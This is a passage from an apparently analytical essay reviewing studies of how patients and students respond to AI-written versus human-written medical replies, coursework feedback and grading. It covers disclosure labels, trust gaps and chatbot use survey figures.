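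The label had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the label named a computer than when it named a human, regardless of who had written the reply. The researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other, so with honest labels, an AI reply should still score about 0.17 points above a doctor's reply. A clinic would gain very little patient satisfaction by hiding the AI's role, since replies with no label scored only 0.09 points higher than those labeled as written by a computer.

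Unlabeled replies scored about the same as replies under a human's name, which suggests that people assume unlabeled replies come from a human. Patients in California may assume the same about messages that AI wrote and a clinician skimmed, because AB 3030 lets clinics send these without an AI disclaimer.

When Duke's team asked people to rank disclosures, a third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording is not the most informative option, because it credits the doctor with writing a message that, in this study, software wrote and doctors barely changed.

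People can also think less of medical advice labelled as AI-generated even when the label says a doctor revised it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read identical answers to questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, attributed to a doctor, an AI, or an AI with a doctor revising its work. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both AI labels than under the doctor label, with no detectable difference between the two AI labels. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow the advice under either AI label.

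This seems to contradict the hospital survey, in which most patients wanted AI and doctors together. The doctor's role may explain the difference. The hospital patients wanted the doctor to decide, whereas the label in the experiment described a chatbot whose answers a doctor tidied up. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a combination of AI and humans more when they were assured that humans would make the decisions.

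The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, then offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The share who saved the link did not differ significantly by the advice's labelled source: 19.3% for a doctor, 18.5% for AI, and 22.9% for both. Saving a link is only a slightly better sign of interest than a rating, because it takes one click and doesn't commit anyone to using the service.

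Patients may judge the doctor as well as the text. In the same team's later study, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI, even for administration, as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Clinics therefore have a commercial reason to keep quiet about their use of AI, even if it has only a small effect on satisfaction with a single message.

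What the advice says can matter more than who gives it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found a nurse's advice somewhat more credible than the same advice from AI, but whether the advice matched their expectations made a bigger difference. This is a problem for using patients' ratings to measure quality. Suppose a refill system tells the woman with the blood-pressure tablets to stop taking them until she has had a blood test. She feels fine, so she might well rate that message lower than one that renewed her prescription and missed the problem.

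### The fear of being treated as an average

The best-known explanation for distrust of medical AI is *uniqueness neglect*, a worry that a machine will overlook what is different about one's own case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed it in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, based on a series of experiments on real and hypothetical choices. In one experiment, 40% of participants signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider and 26% for one by AI, according to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI was described as personalised, when it only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

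That last result suggests the later labelling experiments may understate how strongly people feel about their own care, because participants were judging messages to imaginary patients.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, argued that the 2019 paper had overlooked a preference for more accurate AI in its own data. Three of the experiments asked people to compare a human with an AI on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. When the AI was more accurate, the average answer favoured it in every comparison, at 4.64 or higher. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They argued that being human is one advantage a provider can have, and that enough accuracy or a low enough price can outweigh it. The two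 sides then largely agreed about the facts, and the Michigan experiment fits their shared view.

The worry about being overlooked is sometimes justified. The refill system that had only pharmacy records would have treated the woman with the unread kidney test as an ordinary case. But a doctor can make the same mistake, and Bracic and colleagues cite research in which people leaned towards an AI diagnosis if they thought clinicians would ignore what was particular to them. A patient whose doctors have dismissed their pain for years may not expect a human to consider their case more carefully than an AI would.

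### Why people who prefer doctors ask chatbots

In Pew's June 2026 survey, the most common reason for using chatbots for health information was speed, cited by 28% of all adults, or about four in five of those who used them for health. Also among all adults, 22% used them because they were free or cheap, and 18% to ask about things they were uncomfortable talking about. The last figure supports a 2020 suggestion by Longoni and colleagues that patients might prefer AI for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted infections.

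Many people use chatbots to supplement doctor visits rather than replace them. In the same survey, 22% of adults used one to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These uses are compatible with preferring doctors, since a patient who wants her doctor to diagnose her can still want a chatbot to explain a term like "creatinine" when the doctor's office is closed.

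The first question people ask a chatbot often has little at stake, but deciding whether to see a doctor can be the most important decision in an illness. If the chatbot wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, no professional gets a chance to correct the mistake.

Cost and waiting probably explain less of people's use of chatbots for health than they seem to. The Star reports that younger and lower-income people have used AI to fill gaps in care, and in Pew's October survey people without health insurance were more likely than others to use chatbots. Yet in June, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. People with good access to doctors use chatbots too, probably because they already use them for other things. Poorer people may use them less often but have fewer alternatives when they do.

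Heavy use of chatbots is weak evidence that patients would accept software in place of a clinician. It shows that they want quick, cheap, private answers, and a clinic could partly meet that need with a nurse on the telephone.

A fairer test would offer refill patients a doctor or the software for the same fee, and randomly vary whether the doctor was free tonight, in three days or in three weeks. The share choosing software when the doctor was free tonight would measure how many prefer it, and any further increase at three weeks would measure how many chose it only to avoid the wait. Utah's pilots could supply some of this evidence if the state published how many patients ask for a doctor and how long they then wait.

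### Who wants a person, and for what

Patients are much more comfortable with AI for some tasks than for others. In focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), participants rated their comfort with different uses from 1 to 5. An AI scribe scored 4.24, AI support for reading scans 4.00, and AI messages in the patient portal 3.68. An artificial human giving them a new diagnosis on a video call scored 1.68. Focus groups are small, but the order makes sense because comfort fell as the software took over more of the contact with patients.

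The evidence on severity is mixed. When Busch and colleagues asked hospital patients how far AI should go, 34.0% accepted it even for severe conditions such as cancer, 26.7% only up to conditions such as appendicitis, and 27.9% only for minor illnesses such as a cold. The remaining 11.4% didn't want it at all. But in Duke's experiment, the AI label lowered satisfaction no more for a message about a possible cancer than for one about a refill. Duke's respondents were reading about somebody else's scan, and the study may also have been too small to detect a difference.

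Use of AI for health varies with age more than opinions of it do. Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. In the hospital survey, age had no significant association with patients' general view of AI in medicine. However, 66.7% of patients over 48 were concerned that AI would reduce their contact with doctors, compared with 57.4% of younger patients.

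Views of AI differ most between the sick and the well. Among hospital patients who called their health very good, 6.6% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 55.8% of those in very poor health. Half of the healthier group would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, but only a quarter of the sicker group would. Only about 200 patients were in very poor health, and their answers could reflect depression or bad experiences of medicine in general. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about polls of the general public, because healthy people outnumber the patients who would have to deal with the software most. It also supports Tavory and Pelled's argument about patients' dependence.

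People who knew more about AI tended to view it more positively: 83.3% of self-described experts were positive, compared with 38.0% of people who had never heard of it. But greater familiarity may not win patients over. Americans know far more about AI than they did in 2024, yet the Ohio State polls show them becoming less open to it in their care.

Distrust of the health system can make people either less or more willing to use AI. Bracic and colleagues cite studies in which few patients trusted health systems to use AI responsibly, and others in which people who mistrusted medicine also mistrusted its AI. But someone who distrusts her clinic may trust a chatbot she picked herself. In Pew's October survey, 47% of uninsured people who got information from health care providers called it highly accurate, compared with 67% of insured people. Uninsured people were also more likely to ask chatbots.

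A single rule that doctors make the final decision on diagnoses would suit most of the patients in these surveys. Far fewer would insist that a doctor take the notes or explain every lab result. The surveys don't show what patients prefer for refills, because none asked them to choose between a $4 renewal tonight and a doctor in three weeks. A majority preference also wouldn't settle what the minority is entitled to, and the patients who most want a person are disproportionately those too ill to look for one.

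## What students say they want and what they choose

Students, like patients, often ask chatbots for help while trusting a professional more. Between August and October 2024, Michael Henderson and colleagues surveyed students at four Australian universities. Among those who had used AI for feedback on their work and compared it with their teachers' feedback, 90.5% called the teachers' feedback somewhat or very trustworthy, and 60.1% said the same of the AI's. But similar shares found the AI's feedback (83.9%) and the teachers' feedback (82.2%) helpful.

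FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* reports that 41.3% of students called teacher feedback "very helpful", compared with 24.4% for AI, a wider gap than in the overall helpfulness figures.

### Who answered the Australian survey

These figures cover only students who said they used generative AI for their studies. According to Student Voice AI's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more*, 6,960 of these students answered the question about feedback. Of those, 49.7% had asked AI for feedback, and 3,328 compared it with feedback from teachers. Open Forum's *How students use* (2025) says that nearly half of the surveyed students use AI for feedback, but doesn't mention that only those who already used AI were asked.

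The comparison also leaves out many of the students who trust AI least. Among those who had never asked AI for feedback, 28.7% gave distrust as a reason, so AI would probably have scored below 60.1% if everyone had rated it. Another 28.1% didn't know they could ask for it. Only 6% said they valued human connection, according to FE News.

Only 5% of the invited students took part, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also two years old. Buckingham Shum, who worked on it, and Girdler repeat the researchers' caution that very few students had by then received AI feedback based on their own course materials. Students might trust a chatbot more if it had the assignment brief and the marking criteria.

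### Before and after learning the source

Surveys can't separate students' opinions of feedback from their opinions of who wrote it. Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *AI or Human?*, a study of 457 students at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Each student rated human and AI comments on coursework, then learned which was which and rated them again.

EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024) reports that students at first saw no difference in quality or friendliness between the AI's comments and the human's. Once they knew the source, they lowered their ratings of the AI's comments or raised their ratings of the human's. Before the researchers told them, 274 of the 457 students (60%) had guessed the source correctly, compared with about half expected by chance. Students who guessed wrongly tended to rate the AI's comments higher.

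A 2026 article by Nazaretsky and others reports the same shift among 472 students. Glessmer explains in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)* that most students who didn't know the source attributed the better comments to the teacher. After they learned the source, they rated the AI's comments as much less genuine.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same method at a UK university in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*. Their results show how much ratings can change when students learn who wrote the feedback. They analysed responses from 82 psychology students, who rated three sets of comments on their own statistics assignments. A teaching assistant wrote one set, the AI model Claude wrote another, and Claude revised the assistant's comments for the third. The table gives average ratings out of 5, before and after students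 learned the source.

| Source of the comments | Usefulness | Objectivity | Genuineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.11 → 4.01 | 4.11 → 3.67 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.17 → 3.25 | 3.31 → 3.39 | 3.19 → 3.32 |
| Teaching assistant, revised by AI | 4.03 → 3.99 | 4.07 → 4.08 | 3.82 → 3.84 |

The only clear change was in the AI's genuineness rating, which fell by 0.44 points. Students thought the AI's comments almost as useful as before, and still rated them above the assistants' on all three measures. But when asked how credible each *source* was, they gave the assistants 4.18 and the AI 3.28. Zhang and colleagues call this a strong bias against AI. The bias is against the author more than the comments, so a university can label AI comments honestly without expecting students to find them much less useful. Duke's patient panel showed much the same pattern when it rated replies to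 messages.

Each assistant had about 30 students to comment on, so these results may reflect workload as much as how well people give feedback. A tutor with more time might have done better than the AI.

Students didn't lower their ratings of the third set of comments after learning the source, and the set's credibility score of 4.04 was close to that of the assistants' own comments. A person wrote the third set and the AI revised it, so the result doesn't directly support having teachers approve AI drafts. The experiment didn't test that arrangement, which Swanson's marking tool uses.

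Students' ratings are also a poor guide to quality. In *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) had experts assess 979 pieces of feedback, and the experts found the AI feedback about as good as the human feedback. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the source was. Like the other 2026 article, this paper has 472 students, so the two probably draw on the same group and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

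Conversely, students use the quality of a comment to guess who wrote it, as *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) points out. A student who expects AI to be vague will assume a vague comment came from AI and trust the comment less as a result.

### One tutor under two names

In those experiments the human's comments differed from the AI's. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, removed that difference by having the same human tutor play both parts. In two text chats, 27 students on introductory programming courses explained what pieces of code did, believing that one tutor was human and the other was AI.

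Students liked both tutors and saw few differences in the teaching. They rated the supposedly human tutor somewhat higher for connection and enjoyment, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In interviews, many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. The tutor's encouragement therefore lost some of its value when students thought it came from a machine.

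Believing that the tutor was human made some students work harder, but it made others worry about making mistakes or asking too many questions. Students also wrote more casually to the "human" and more explicitly to the "AI", because they expected a person to understand a loosely worded question.

Students' actions after reading a comment may be better evidence than their ratings of it. Morris and Maes (*Same Feedback, Different Source*, 2026) recruited 150 adults online for a coding tutorial and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted code. Their average age was 37, and they were not enrolled on a course. An AI model wrote all the comments, but the researchers told 50 participants that a teaching assistant had written them. That group waited a minute for each comment, as did one of the two groups who knew the comments came from AI.

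Participants who believed a human was reading their code spent more time on the tutorial than those who waited equally long for AI comments. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, but it narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several measures. The comparison also left out the 23 people who didn't believe the label, and whatever made the others believe it might also have made them work longer.

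Those 23 wrote simpler programs and spent less time on them than people who knew they were getting AI comments. Morris and Maes suggest that falsely claiming comments come from a human may put learners off more than honestly labelling them as AI. They treat this finding as exploratory, and participants had reason to doubt the claim, since few teaching assistants can read a program and comment on it within a minute. But a teacher who sends AI comments under her own name runs a similar risk if her students become suspicious.

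*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* reports another experiment, with 70 graduate students, in which students revised their essays less after AI feedback than after a teacher's. This matters more than a rating of genuineness, because a comment on a draft does little good unless the student acts on it. The results of such studies vary, however, and Morris and Maes cite a review of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback.

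### What students want from each source

Students tend to say they value software for being available and teachers for knowing what matters. The Australian students liked being able to ask AI at any hour, get an answer at once and keep asking without feeling like a burden. They said teachers understood the assignment and the subject better.

Many students also liked not being judged. One said AI "allows me to ask stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher". Another found teachers' feedback "more challenging but rewarding" and doubted how helpful AI was because it seemed to confirm what they already thought.

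Students can find AI feedback encouraging without finding it valuable. In *Beyond artificial encouragement*, Thomson, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 15 trainee teachers at an Australian college two sets of comments on an essay, one from an experienced lecturer and one from ChatGPT-4. Of the nine who answered a survey, eight found the AI's comments supportive, but only two found them valuable overall. All nine said they learned what to do next from the lecturer's comments, while only three said the same of the AI's.

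Thomson and colleagues call this a "praise paradox", but they had instructed ChatGPT to be supportive and to stress the essay's strengths, which they acknowledge probably made the problem worse. A different instruction might well have produced tougher comments, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can criticise usefully.

A better prompt would help less with the students' wish for recognition. One trainee said, "My teacher knows my work and how far I've come." ChatGPT had no access to the trainees' earlier essays. A system with access could point out progress since the last essay, but the programming students' doubts suggest that some students would not be fully satisfied, because they want a person to notice their progress.

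Student Voice AI's *Review finds varied student preferences for AI and teacher feedback* summarises a review by Yağmur Öztürk and Ayça Çebi in which some students preferred feedback from teachers, some preferred it from AI, and many wanted a combination. *Human and AI-generated feedback in higher education* (Guardia-Paniura, Cueva-Luza and colleagues, 2026) reports that students preferred people for individual needs and emotional support.

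Sarah Rose and colleagues heard similar views from 25 volunteers at five UK institutions in spring 2025. Student Voice AI's *Students describe potential and limits of AI in assessment feedback* reports that participants thought AI feedback might be objective and tailored to the individual, but doubted its accuracy and feared losing dialogue with an expert. They discussed possible uses of AI, not comments they had received in the study. A group of 25 volunteers also can't show how common these views are.

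A "combination" could mean that the student asks software about a first draft and the teacher comments on the second, or that a teacher approves everything the software sends. Requiring approval would remove privacy, one of the software's main attractions, for students who ask a chatbot what they are ashamed to ask their teacher. For adults' practice work, private use of the software with a teacher available on request fits these preferences better than prior review. A school would have to give children less privacy so that an adult sees alarming messages.

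### When the comment comes with a mark

Students usually care more about a mark than about a comment on a draft. *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* found that students liked AI feedback on grammar and organisation but generally preferred human evaluation, especially for subjective tasks. They also wanted the option of having a person review the result.

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, asked 27 students on an American programming course to compare human and AI marking of final projects. Teaching assistants had already marked the projects, and ChatGPT then marked them using the same criteria. About 60% of the students thought the teaching assistants' marking was fairer and 55% trusted it more, while 57% found the AI's feedback clearer.

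The students judged the assistants fairer even though the AI had given higher marks overall. This preference is more convincing than if the AI had been stricter, because people usually have a reason to call the higher mark fair. However, the AI's marks were a second opinion on finished work, and each of the 27 students accounts for nearly four percentage points in the results.

Clear feedback was not necessarily accurate. One group, which received 29 out of 68, said ChatGPT had marked features as missing that were in their program. A student who reads a clear explanation for each criterion may trust the mark too much unless she knows her work well enough to object.

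The trainee teachers had the opposite problem, as ChatGPT gave a credit to an essay that the human markers had failed and its top grade to another that they had only passed. One trainee preferred the AI's feedback "because it passed me", but admitted this wasn't fair. Students who could choose their marker might well reason the same way, so their choices would be weak evidence of whether they wanted a human marker.

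### Pupils and their parents

All these students were adults or close to it, and they had chosen their courses. Schoolchildren have less say over which software they use and depend more on their teachers, so university students' preference for private AI feedback is weak evidence of what a 12-year-old needs.

In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, half of the high-school students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. This supports Noddings's worry about what happens when software takes over part of the relationship, but the survey recorded how students felt and did not compare classes with and without AI. "Using AI in class" also covers both a student who works alone with a tutoring program and one whose teacher uses a chatbot to start a discussion.

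Parents may worry more about AI's effect on pupils' thinking than about its effect on relationships. In surveys published by the research institute RAND in 2025, about six in ten American parents and more than half of high-school pupils agreed that greater use of AI would harm pupils' critical thinking. Having a teacher approve every AI message would do little to address that worry if pupils still let the software do their work.

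In *They Want You To Read Their Work*, a 2025 study by Doyle and colleagues, teachers expected AI feedback tools to save time and make feedback less subjective, but feared that the tools would harm their relationships with students, fail to meet individual needs and erode teachers' skills. The students in the study largely agreed.

None of this shows what pupils would choose. In the British maths trial, pupils didn't know whether a tutor or Google's model had written the messages, so they could not choose between them. A school could test this by offering pupils ten minutes with either a teacher or the software, at the same time of day, and counting how many picked each. It would also need to check which pupils learned more, because a child may pick whichever gives away the answer.

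### Two complaints

Filing a formal complaint takes more effort than answering a survey, so it is better evidence that someone cares. In 2025 the New York Times reported that a business student at Northeastern University in Boston had found an instruction to ChatGPT left in her lecturer's notes. The course rules barred students from using AI without authorisation. She asked the university to refund her tuition for the class, a little over $8,000, and it refused.

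In November 2025 the Guardian described a similar dispute at the University of Staffordshire in England. Students hoping to change careers through a coding course objected to slides that seemed to be AI-made and to an AI voice that read some of them aloud. In one video the voice briefly switched to a Spanish accent. A student told the lecturer during a recorded class that he didn't want GPT to teach him. The university said the course had met its academic standards.

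Both groups objected partly to a double standard, since their universities restricted students' own use of AI. They also felt they had spent money or time to get an expert's attention. One of the Australian trainees similarly said, "I feel like I pay for the human professional with experience". A lecturer might have answered much of this objection if she had been open about using AI to draft slides, corrected them and taught from them herself.

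Two disputes can't show how many students feel this way. Satisfied students rarely make the news, and some dissatisfied students may keep quiet because the lecturer marks their work. Students also can't complain about AI they don't notice. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course always identified the source of their feedback, but elsewhere in the study, students distinguished a large language model's comments from a human's with only 51.25% accuracy, close to chance.
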